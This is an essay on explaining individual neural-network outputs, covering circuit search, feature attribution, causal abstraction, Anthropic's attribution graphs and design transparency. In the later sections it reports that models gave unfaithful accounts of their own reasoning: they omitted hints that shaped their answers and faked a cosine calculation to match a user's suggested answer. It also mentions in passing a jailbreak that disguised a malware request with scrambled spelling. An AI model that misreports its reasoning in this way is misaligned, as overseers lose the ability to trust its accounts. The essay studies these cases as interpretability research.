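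These theorems rule out a method that is fast on *every* network, including those built to be difficult. Trained networks may be easier, and Barceló and colleagues list their focus on the worst case as a limitation. Engineers regularly solve large NP-complete problems with programs called SAT solvers, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest using similar techniques to find circuits. They also prove that a more modest search, for a "quasi-minimal" circuit, is fast. Such a circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one part that it needs to do so. Repeatedly halving the range of candidates finds one in a network of a million parts with about 20 tests, though it may include many parts that contribute nothing.

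The applicant may not need the smallest change either. Anyone who can run the network can check a proposed change in one run, and advice to change six answers is still useful even if changing five would have been enough.

General claims are harder to check. "The network refuses everyone with a debt of 2 or more" covers every possible applicant, so checking such a claim is the coNP-complete task in the table. Causal explanation in Woodward's sense needs a generalisation, so this result is more troubling for causal explanation than the result about smallest changes.

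Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, gives an example of how testing can fall short. A program that recognised digits read each image as 16 blocks, each of which could take four values. Eleven of the blocks were enough to determine every prediction on 510 test images, but fifteen were necessary over all 4.3 billion possible images. Simas could establish this without running every image because the program was a decision tree, whose branches sorted the possible images into groups that could be compared directly. Deep networks do not usually have a structure that allows this.

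Some proofs are still possible for small networks. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for circuits using software that can prove statements about a network over a continuous range of inputs. They start with the whole network and try removing one part at a time. They leave a part out only if the software proves that the remaining circuit's output stays close to the network's throughout a small range around the chosen images. For comparison, they run the same search but check only the images themselves, then test whether the resulting circuits' outputs also stay close to the network's across the range.

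| Task | Parts of the network | Circuits from the ordinary search that held up | Average time for the search with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 19% | 10 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 47% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28% | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft position on a taxiway | 8 filters | 10% | 3 minutes |

The ordinary search took less than a third of a second on average, but most of its circuits failed somewhere in the range. The proven circuits all held up and were only slightly larger, averaging 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6 for digits. The digit network has 10,479 weights and constants, whereas large language models have billions. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current proof software cannot handle the most advanced models, so researchers have to rely on the kind of testing that often failed here.

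### Scores that mislead

Feature attribution avoids the search by giving each input a score for its share in the output. One popular method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which were proposed in game theory as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. To calculate them, one starts from a baseline, switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the output, then averages each input's changes over every possible order.

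For the applicant with a debt of 3 and two missed payments, and a baseline of zero for both, there are two orders:

| Order | Change due to debt | Change due to missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 0 to 2, so 2 | 2 to 3, so 1 |
| Missed payments first | 0 to 3, so 3 | 0 to 0, so 0 |
| Average | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Missed payments receive 0.5, a sixth of the total, but removing them would not reverse the refusal. An applicant would be wrong to conclude from the 0.5 that missed payments helped cause the refusal.

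The calculation is correct, but it divides up the score, and the applicant asked about the decision. If we count refusal as 1 and approval as 0 and repeat the calculation, debt receives 1 and missed payments receive 0. The result also depends on the baseline. If we start from an approved applicant with a debt of 1 and the same two missed payments, debt receives all 3 points of the score.

Choosing the right output and baseline does not remove every difficulty. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general result about methods with two properties:

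- A *complete* method gives scores that add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Here 2.5 and 0.5 add up to 3.
- A *linear* method gives the sum of two models the sum of their separate scores. Here h1 contributes 2 to debt, and h2 contributes 0.5 to each input.

The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Under these assumptions, someone who sees only the attributions may do no better than random guessing at predicting how the model responds to small changes, detecting whether it relies on a misleading feature, or finding recourse.

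A rival's network, for example, replaces h1 with max(0, 2d/3) and is otherwise identical to the lender's. The two networks give the same score for each of the four combinations in the Shapley calculation, so their Shapley values are the same. Integrated Gradients, another complete and linear method, adds up the output's sensitivity to each input along a straight line from the baseline. It gives 2.6 to debt and 0.4 to missed payments in both networks. But if the applicant lowers the debt to 1.5, the lender's network gives a score of 0.5 and approves the loan, while the rival's gives a score of 1 and refuses it. The applicant couldn't learn from either set of attributions whether paying off half the debt would get the loan approved.

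Running each network once with a debt of 1.5 would answer the question. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly conclude that once someone has defined the task precisely, running the model repeatedly can work better than many complex attribution methods. Their theorem is therefore an argument against a kind of summary, and it does not undermine causal explanation by experiment. But it is a problem for people who receive the scores and cannot run the model.

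Ranking a network's inputs raises a further problem when two of them carry nearly the same information, as income and savings might, because equally accurate networks may rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful to each such network, stay the same across all of them, and always place one input above the other. A lender that retrains its network every month therefore cannot promise a ranking that is faithful, stable and complete. The proof does not rule out explaining what this month's network did with one application.

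Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose criteria for deciding when to trust explanations of this kind. They argue that because researchers usually have no correct explanation to compare a method's results with, the results should at least be consistent. A method should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones. If z is an input together with its output and X(z) is its explanation, then X(z₁) and X(z₂) must be within some tolerance δ of each other whenever z₁ and z₂ are within ε. The tolerances depend on the context, and a weaker version allows occasional exceptions where different cases deserve the same explanation. Several methods with the same goal should also agree about the same case, but one method's explanation of a case should not match another's explanation of a very different case.

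Popular methods fail these tests. Schuster and Boge cite experiments in which saliency maps looked very similar for trained networks and untrained ones with random weights. In other experiments, adding a constant to every input changed the maps although the predictions stayed the same. Some studies found that SHAP and LIME, another attribution method, rarely agree.

Passing the tests is weaker evidence for an explanation than failing them is against it. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients nearly agree about the lender's network, and both still attribute part of its decision to missed payments. Schuster and Boge accept that consistency does not guarantee correctness, but they are too pessimistic about whether explanations can be checked against anything. If an explanation implies that the applicant would have got the loan without the missed payments, running the network once without them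 can refute it.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Rival explanations can also pass the same tests equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the rivals in networks small enough for a very thorough search. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, had learned XOR, a function that is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

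They first ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a simple logical step, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activations. On average, each circuit had 535.8 interpretations that worked.

Méloux and colleagues also tried the reverse approach, starting with an algorithm and looking for units that might carry out its steps. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether the first is 1 and the second 0, or the other way round. They tested two candidate algorithms by changing an intermediate step in the algorithm and the matching activations in the network to see whether both gave the same result. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

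As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced these numbers, up to about four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 circuits that reproduced what those layers did.

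Some of this variety is harmless. In the lender's network, h1 and h2 are each enough for the refusal, so each counts as a circuit that reproduces it, and the findings are compatible. They conflict when someone presents one circuit as *the* way the network reaches its decision. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they came from interventions and support different accounts of the intermediate steps.

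Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation is good enough for prediction or control. That is reasonable when all the competing explanations imply the same thing about the change someone wants to make. But a developer who plans to delete a unit needs to know whether the network relies on it, and competing circuits may imply different answers. In their experiments, preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one circuit. They think stricter standards might help, such as requiring an explanation to account for every activation and to justify whatever it leaves out.

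Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, recommend a similar discipline. They point out that finding a part with a causal effect does not reveal what the part does. In one study, researchers located layers of a language model that carried factual information, but changing those layers did not reliably change the facts the model gave. Vilas and colleagues want researchers to ask how likely their method would be to detect the mistake if a proposed mechanism did not exist. They also recommend testing the mechanism under new conditions and comparing it with plausible alternatives and with an untrained network.

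### When other parts make up for a missing one

Removing a part can also be misleading, because the rest of the network may compensate for the loss. Adolfi and colleagues note that one circuit can take over when another fails, and Kadem and Zheng describe backup attention heads that do this.

Suppose the lender's network had another unit, b = max(0, d − 1 − h1), whose activation is added to the score. In normal use b is 0 for every applicant, because h1 is never less than d − 1. An applicant with a debt of 3 and no missed payments has an h1 of 2, an h2 of 0 and a score of 2. If a developer sets h1 to 0, b rises to 2, so the score stays at 2 and the network still refuses the loan. The developer might conclude that h1 does nothing, although h1 supplied the whole score before the change.

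The developer can avoid this mistake by holding b at its normal value of 0 while removing h1. The score then falls to 0 and the network approves the loan. Both experiments are legitimate. The first shows what would happen if the network lost h1, and the second shows what h1 contributed to this decision.

Testing units one at a time can miss a unit that matters, and it can also make units seem essential when the network could do without them. Hadad and colleagues illustrate the second error using a network that computes x − x + x, with a separate unit for each term. For any positive x, removing any one unit changes the result, so all three seem essential. But removing the first two together leaves the result unchanged.

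Changing two parts together solves the problem in both examples, but a network with a million parts has about 500 billion pairs. Hadad and colleagues prove that their one-at-a-time search avoids the second error if a circuit must stay accurate however the activations outside it vary within a suitable range. That guarantee again depends on proof software that works only for fairly small networks.

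### Does a simple explanation have to be wrong?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that any explanation simpler than the model it explains must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. Schuster and Boge describe a similar trade-off. In their view, the most faithful explanation is a complete description of the network, which nobody could take in, and an explanation becomes easier to grasp as it leaves out more detail. They cite Anders Søgaard's proposal to look for the best compromise by minimising a weighted sum of the explanation's size and its discrepancy from the model.

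Rudin's argument works for an explanation that has to give an answer for every input. "Refuse if the debt is 2 or more, otherwise approve" is simpler than the lender's network, but it is wrong about someone with a debt of 1.5 and three missed payments, whom the network refuses. Without "otherwise approve", the rule covers only applicants with a debt of 2 or more, and it is right about all of them. For these applicants, h1 is at least 1 and h2 is never negative, so the score is always at least 1.

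An explanation of one output therefore has to be true only of that case and the alternatives in question, not reproduce the whole model. Simas likewise distinguishes explaining a single prediction from preserving a system's response to every possible input. Schuster and Boge suggest that a developer needs a more faithful explanation than a user who is deciding whether to trust a prediction. It would be better to say that the user's explanation can cover fewer cases, since it would fail its purpose if it were false about the user's own case.

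Leaving cases out does not guarantee a short explanation, though. Suppose a network reports whether the number of "yes" answers among a thousand is odd. Changing any one answer changes the output, so the smallest sufficient reason contains all thousand answers. Someone who thinks of counting the "yes" answers can still explain the output in a sentence. The length of an explanation depends partly on the terms people use to describe the network, and no method is certain to find terms that make it short.

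The number of cases an explanation has to cover also affects its length. When Hadad and colleagues allowed each input value of their digit network to vary by 0.005, the proven circuits contained an average of 14.5 of its 31 neurons. When they allowed ten times as much variation, the average rose to 28.8, nearly the whole network.

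## How far can single outputs of large models be traced today?

Proof software cannot yet handle large language models, so researchers trace their outputs by experiment. Some guess which algorithm a network carries out and test whether the network behaves accordingly. Others start with one output and work backwards through the activations that led to it.

### Testing a proposed algorithm

The first approach is causal abstraction. Researchers propose a simple algorithm, match each of its variables to a part of the network, and check whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part. They change the network by activation patching, which replaces some of its activations with those from a different input. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls these swaps interchange interventions and describes them as a key method for assessing causal abstraction.

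Suppose the proposed algorithm is Geiger and colleagues' three-step circuit, which checks whether each of two pairs of inputs matches and then whether the two answers agree. Suppose also that the inputs are letters. For A, A, B, C, the answers are yes and no, so the output is no. For D, E, F, F, the first answer is no. If we replace the first answer in the first run with this "no", both answers are no and the output should change to yes. To test this prediction, we copy the activations of the pair of hidden units that corresponds to the first answer from the second run into the first.

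*Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory behind such tests. Researchers repeat the swap for many pairs of inputs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of outputs that the algorithm predicts correctly. At 100 per cent the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network, and below that it is an approximate one.

A variable can be stored across several hidden units. Suppose a network stores one as the sum of two activations, a and b. Researchers can convert the pair to s = a + b and t = a − b, replace only s with its value from another run, and convert back. The conversion is called an alignment map. If the activations are 3 and 1 in the first run and 5 and 5 in the second, then s is 4 in the first run and 10 in the second. Replacing the first run's s with 10 and leaving t at 2 changes a to 6 and b to 4.

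Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, object that this freedom can make the test worthless. The map above is linear, since it only adds and subtracts activations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linear maps. They prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can be matched perfectly with any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, mainly that different inputs produce different activations and that the later layers can still produce every output. Roughly speaking, a complicated enough map can identify the input from its activations, compute the algorithm's result itself, and write in activations that lead to the right output.

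Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this on networks that could not perform the tasks. In one task, a language model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers reached 100 per cent accuracy with untrained language models that had random weights. In a task like the letter-matching one, they reached more than 80 per cent with untrained networks.

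Researchers can avoid this problem by allowing only linear maps, and most already do, on the hypothesis that networks store information linearly. But there is growing evidence that networks store some information in other ways, which a linear map could miss. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be, though their experiments suggest a partial answer. As a language model's training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a near-perfect match, so a map's complexity can be informative even when its accuracy is not. Researchers can also fit the same kind of map to an untrained network, as Vilas and colleagues recommend, and discount any algorithm that fits the untrained network as well as the trained one.

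The theorem does not affect simpler interventions that need no alignment map, such as setting h1 to 0 in the lender's network. It is a problem for concluding that a network computes a particular variable just because a swap guided by some map succeeded. This adds to the difficulty Méloux and colleagues found, that several algorithms fit one small network.

### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that led to one output, and researchers can build it without first guessing which algorithm the model uses. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the best-known version in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from 2024.

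The first step is to find parts that people can interpret. Transformers alternate between attention layers, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process the information at each word with hidden units similar to the lender's. A single hidden unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers using its own units, which they call features. Training penalises the transcoder for departing from the original layers' outputs and for activating many features at once. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a time. To label a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly.

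Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives the *replacement model*, which is an imperfect copy of the original. For a small 18-layer language model, the best replacement predicted the same next word as the original in about half of the cases tested. The test used only cases where the original was right but less than 80 per cent confident, so they were harder than average. The reconstruction error (0 for a perfect copy) was about 11.5 per cent for the small model and 21.7 per cent for Haiku.

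For any particular prompt, the researchers can remove the mismatch by adding a correction wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activations and by fixing the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The resulting *local replacement model* gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. It may still respond differently to changes, because it can reach the same output by different steps.

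The graph maps this local model. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the corrections and the most likely outputs. The weight of an arrow is the activation of the node it starts from, multiplied by the strength of the connection. The weights of all the arrows into a feature add up to the feature's total before any cutoff.

The same arithmetic applies to h2 in the lender's network. For the applicant with a debt of 3 and two missed payments, h2 receives 3 from debt, 2 from missed payments and −4 from its constant, for a total of 1. But an input's contribution can differ from how much h2 would change without that input. Without the missed payments, the total would be −1, which the unit replaces with 0, so h2 would fall by 1, not 2.

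Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. They rescale the weights so that those entering each node add up to 1, then estimate a node's influence on the output by adding up the strengths of all the paths between them. A path's strength is the product of the weights along it. If A is the table of rescaled weights, then A² gives the paths with two arrows, A³ those with three, and so on, so the total influence is A + A² + A³ + … . Keeping only the most influential nodes typically makes the graph ten times smaller and reduces the share of the behaviour it explains by about 20 per cent. Heavier pruning leaves more unexplained. For one prompt, reducing the graph from 236 nodes to 27 lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.58, where 1 would mean a complete explanation.

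Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so the researchers group features with similar roles by hand. For example, they can group three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts if all that matters for the prompt is that the word begins with D.

Finally, they test the graph on the original model by suppressing or strengthening a group of features and checking whether other features and the output change as expected. Some of these checks succeed automatically, because the technique fixes activations up to a chosen layer, which forces direct effects before that layer to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

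### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state, or it might simply have learned from its training texts that "Austin" often follows such words.

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that the model uses both a two-step route and a shortcut to get from Dallas to Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features then jointly promote "Austin". The shortcut is a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

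They then intervened on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the capital-naming features largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-naming features instead, the model gave answers that were not capitals. They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the California features. When they replaced the Texas features with these on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

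These results support different answers to different contrastive questions. The model answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento" because the Texas features were active and the California features were not. The capital-naming features explain why it answered "Austin" rather than something that isn't a capital. In Woodward's sense, this is a causal explanation of one output from a commercial language model, and it covers several alternatives that the researchers tested.

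The researchers suppressed features by setting them to negative multiples of their usual values, and some swaps needed unusually strong activations, especially when the replacement was not a US state. As with the attention heads that Kadem and Zheng discuss, a network pushed into such an abnormal state may not show how it normally works.

Lindsey and colleagues applied the same method to a medical question. They described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper abdomen, and asked the model which other symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. The graph contained features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy not named in the prompt. Suppressing those features changed the suggestion to decreased appetite, a symptom of the bile-duct and gallbladder disorders also represented in the graph. This was a textbook case. In a less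 typical one, the researchers could not tell whether the model was weighing the possible diagnoses against each other.

### How often does tracing succeed?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in these the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model did. Anthropic reported that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for prompts of only tens of words. Each graph traces a single word or part of a word, while current models may write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer.

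Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model, where 1 would be a perfect match. Changes to the local replacement model and to the original had similar effects one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so the graphs are more reliable for neighbouring steps than for long chains.

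Some failures occur because the method holds attention patterns fixed. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but does not explain why the model attended to that word. When the model correctly chose option B on a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model had marked B as the correct answer, but not how it had identified 1945 as the right year. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

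Other failures come from what the transcoder misses. When someone disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were corrections, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its origin. A graph also leaves out inactive features, although an output can depend on a feature being switched off. Haiku names Michael Jordan's sport only because features for familiar people suppress the features that promote declining to answer. The researchers found this by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

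In 2026 researchers began to reduce the work involved. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided training a transcoder by using the original hidden units of Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model with eight billion weights. On the Dallas question, their method picked out 257 units, from which they chose 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku. Adjusting any of five groups changed the model's top answer, but adjusting the sixth, for "state", did not. Adjusting a single unit could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

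Two different models and two different methods led to much the same account, which is encouraging. But Arora and colleagues knew which groups they were looking for when they selected the 23 units by hand, and they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily. The same team's *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and labelling.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used another language model to do the annotation. They report that fully annotating a graph can take a researcher one to two hours, while their program does it for about 5 cents for a small graph and about 60 cents for one with nearly 600 features. They tested it on 100 two-step questions about capitals, using Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion weights. The program found a group of features for the intermediate state or country in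 97 cases. In two of the other three, the relevant features were in the graph but the program missed them. Suppressing the groups made the right answer less likely, and doubling their strength made it more likely.

The 97 per cent is not comparable with the earlier estimate of a quarter, because Patel and colleagues chose a task whose intermediate step was already well known and counted a success when the program found it. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. In a more open-ended search, they graphed the model's continuations of 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had a language model select 10 for review, and found two of those interesting. In one, the text said that a highway "begins to follow the North", and the model continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of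 the Flathead River".

Extensions to images are at an earlier stage. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models that process both pictures and text, but relies on human experts to derive the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to image generators, which build up a picture over many steps. Each graph explains one feature at one position and one step, not the whole image.

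### Can a model explain its own output?

Asking the model why it gave an answer would take much less work than tracing the output. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two approaches on the sum 36 + 59. When they asked Haiku how it had reached 95, it described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

The graph contained no such procedure. One set of features estimated the sum at around 92. In parallel, other features detected the final digits 6 and 9 and gave 5 as the last digit of the answer. Together the two results gave 95. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. The match with the graph was imperfect, because suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, when by the same reasoning it should have given 92.

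Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in separate ways. It learned to explain by imitating the human-written explanations in its training texts. Haiku's account correctly justifies 95, but it does not faithfully explain how the model computed that answer.

Reasoning that a model writes before answering, unlike an explanation it gives afterward, can be among the causes of the answer, because the model processes that reasoning as it generates the answer. But the reasoning may omit something else that influenced the answer.

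Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question. If the model switches to the hinted answer only when the hint is present, the hint evidently made the difference, and a faithful account should mention it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests on two models trained to reason at length. When the hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones. The test also detects only omissions of the planted hint, so it cannot show whether the model left out other influences or wrote down other steps that mattered.

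Lindsey and colleagues traced one case of this kind inside the model. They gave Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The written reasoning presented the cosine as 0.8, as if the model had calculated it. In the graph, the 0.8 came from dividing the suggested answer by 5. Suppressing the features for the 4, the 5 or the division moved the model away from 0.8, and when the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. On an easier problem involving the square root of 64, the model found the correct value of 8 whatever the user suggested.

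Comparing the answers with and without the hint was enough to show that the hint mattered. The graph showed how, by tracing the false step in the written reasoning back to the suggested answer. It could not show why the model relied on the hint, because that probably depended on the attention patterns. Lindsey and colleagues also chose an artificial case where they already had a good idea of what they would find.

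### One output or a general capacity?

Philosophers who study mechanisms mostly want to explain capacities, such as the heart's capacity to pump blood, by describing how organised parts produce them. Some apply this approach to neural networks. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that explaining a network piece by piece does not reveal how the trained system works as a whole. They want researchers to uncover its functional organisation with coordinated strategies from the life sciences. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes the mechanistic strategy as dividing a network into functionally relevant parts, locating what each does, and reassembling them to see how they produce the behaviour. Researchers who trace outputs also often compare models to living things. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath liken AI models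 to organisms because nobody programmed their mechanisms intentionally.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field by the kind of explanation it seeks, which must concern the network itself, refer to things that exist inside it, describe a causal process, and be falsifiable. A graph for a single prompt can meet these conditions if researchers test it on the original model. By Kästner and Crook's standard, the same graph would be only a first step, because the parts that produced "Austin" once might not be the ones the model generally uses to find capitals.

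There is some evidence that traced parts have a general role. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in texts that contained no written sum, such as an academic citation where the model could predict that the year of publication ended in 5 from the volume number and the year the journal began. Replacing this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. They also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups that the three languages shared, 20 were active for all three prompts, though only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs.

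A wider comparison gives less reason for confidence. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions, in five language models. Each circuit was the 10 per cent of the model's parts that seemed most important for that example. They then measured what share of each circuit's parts appeared in the circuits for at least half of the examples of the same task.

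With large parts, such as attention heads and whole MLP layers, the median share of recurring parts was 88.6 per cent. Large parts recur because they serve many tasks, and these circuits were hardly specific to their own tasks. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual hidden units were much more specific, but the units that distinguish one task from another vary from example to example, so the median share of recurring units was only 3.9 per cent.

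The trace of a single output can still be correct, since different units can produce the output in different cases. There may still be a general mechanism that people could describe in other terms, as when researchers group different features under "Texas". But a general claim needs its own tests on many inputs. The circuits researchers find also depend on the method they use. When Li and Subramani applied a second method, the two methods' circuits for the same task had less in common than the first method's circuits for different tasks.

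## What is the case for aiming at transparency instead?

Tracing the causes of a single output of a large model is slow and often unsuccessful, so a lender that handles thousands of applications a day could not explain its refusals this way. Several philosophers and computer scientists think the lender should aim instead to be open about the system as a whole, and some of their reasons would hold even if tracing were quick and always worked.

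Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, finds three uses of the word "transparency". Some writers call a system transparent whenever it isn't opaque, and some reserve the word for models simple enough to follow. Most often it means that the public can see a system's code and how it was developed. So a philosopher who argues against "transparency" may object only to studying a network's inner workings, and still recommend that developers publish their test results.

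### What can anyone know about a program?

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, begins with scientists who depend on programs they cannot fully follow. At the Large Hadron Collider, for example, sorting programs discard all but about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second, and some physicists want to be able to check how the programs choose which collisions to keep.

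Creel distinguishes three forms of transparency. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules by which a program turns inputs into outputs. Climate models can lose it as programmers add local fixes that work but have no scientific rationale. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. By running the same calculation in two standard software packages, cosmologists found coding errors that nobody in the field had noticed. *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, including the data and hardware used. Cosmic rays can corrupt the memory of a telescope on a high-altitude balloon, and nobody could discover that by reading the program.

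Someone can have any one of these forms without the others. A large network makes some much harder to get than others:

| Form | The lender's network | A large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The full rule for refusals fits in a sentence | Engineers know the training procedure, but only fragments of what the model learned |
| Structural | Three lines of arithmetic | Engineers can read the code and weights, but mostly cannot say how the parts work together |
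| Run | d = 3, m = 2, h1 = 2, h2 = 1, score 3 | The operator can record the input, the model version, any random choices and the activations |

Creel points out that machine learning involves two algorithms, the one that trains the model and the one the model learns. Engineers understand the first well but not the second, even when they can follow every step of it. Attribution graphs have since recovered parts of what some models learned, such as the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin when a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, so functional transparency is now partly attainable.

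Run transparency is the easiest kind to achieve for anyone who operates the system, and it comes close to a causal account of one output. A record of the run lets someone repeat it with one thing changed, which is an intervention, although the record itself does not show which factors mattered.

A run record can also reveal causes outside the network. Suppose a clerk types a debt of 3 for an applicant who owes 1 and has missed two payments. With the right figure, both hidden units would be 0 and the network would approve the loan. The algorithm and the code are correct, so studying them would not uncover the mistake.

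### Publishing the purpose and the evidence

If the lender tells an applicant that it would have approved the application had their debt been 1.5, the applicant learns what to change but not why the lender judges people by their debts. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, object that such counterfactuals take the fairness of the system for granted. If a network disadvantages an ethnic group by using postcodes, no counterfactual will mention ethnicity. A counterfactual that does mention ethnicity may look damning even if the designers included ethnicity to make the predictions fairer. People can often detect discrimination only by looking at the pattern across many decisions.

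Loi and colleagues want organisations to publish what the public needs in order to judge whether a system's decisions are justified. They call this *design publicity*, and it has four parts:

- *value transparency*: the system's goal, the moral limits on how it pursues that goal, and why both are worth respecting;
- *translation transparency*: how the designers turned the goal and limits into quantities a computer can work with;
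- *performance transparency*: how the designers tested the system, on what data, and with what results;
- *consistency transparency*: proof that the operator applies the same rules to everyone.

Their main example is a stadium that considers using face recognition to keep out terrorists. The goal is security without unfairness or too much disruption. The vendor translates this goal by assuming that letting in one terrorist is no worse than turning away one innocent fan, and trains the system to make as many correct decisions as possible. It translates fairness as equal error rates across races and genders. It then publishes the error rates and the conditions under which the system works best, such as good lighting.

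Each of these choices is open to challenge, which is why Loi and colleagues want them published. If one of 50,000 visitors is a terrorist, a system that admits everybody will be right 99.998 per cent of the time, so the number of correct decisions is a bad measure of security. Anyone who reads the vendor's translation can point out this flaw, which an explanation of why the system stopped one particular fan would not reveal.

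Loi and colleagues also have to deal with decisions that turn out to be wrong, since any lender that relies on predictions will refuse some people who would have repaid. They draw on the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that a person's share of society's goods is just if it results from just institutions, and that we should judge institutions by their general tendencies. They treat an algorithm as a small institution. If it pursues justifiable goals to a justifiable degree, and the operator applies it consistently, all its decisions are justified, including those based on mistaken predictions.

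A refused applicant might accept all this and still ask the lender to make an exception. Loi and colleagues reply with the example of a hospital that allocates scarce treatment by lottery, but where the person in charge recognises the head physician's son and gives him a place. This arbitrary exception denies other patients equal respect. If the hospital made the same exception for everyone who wanted one, the lottery would no longer achieve its purpose. Retraining raises a similar problem, because two identical applicants may get different answers a month apart. Loi and colleagues therefore want operators of high-stakes systems to announce such changes and justify them by a considerable improvement in performance.

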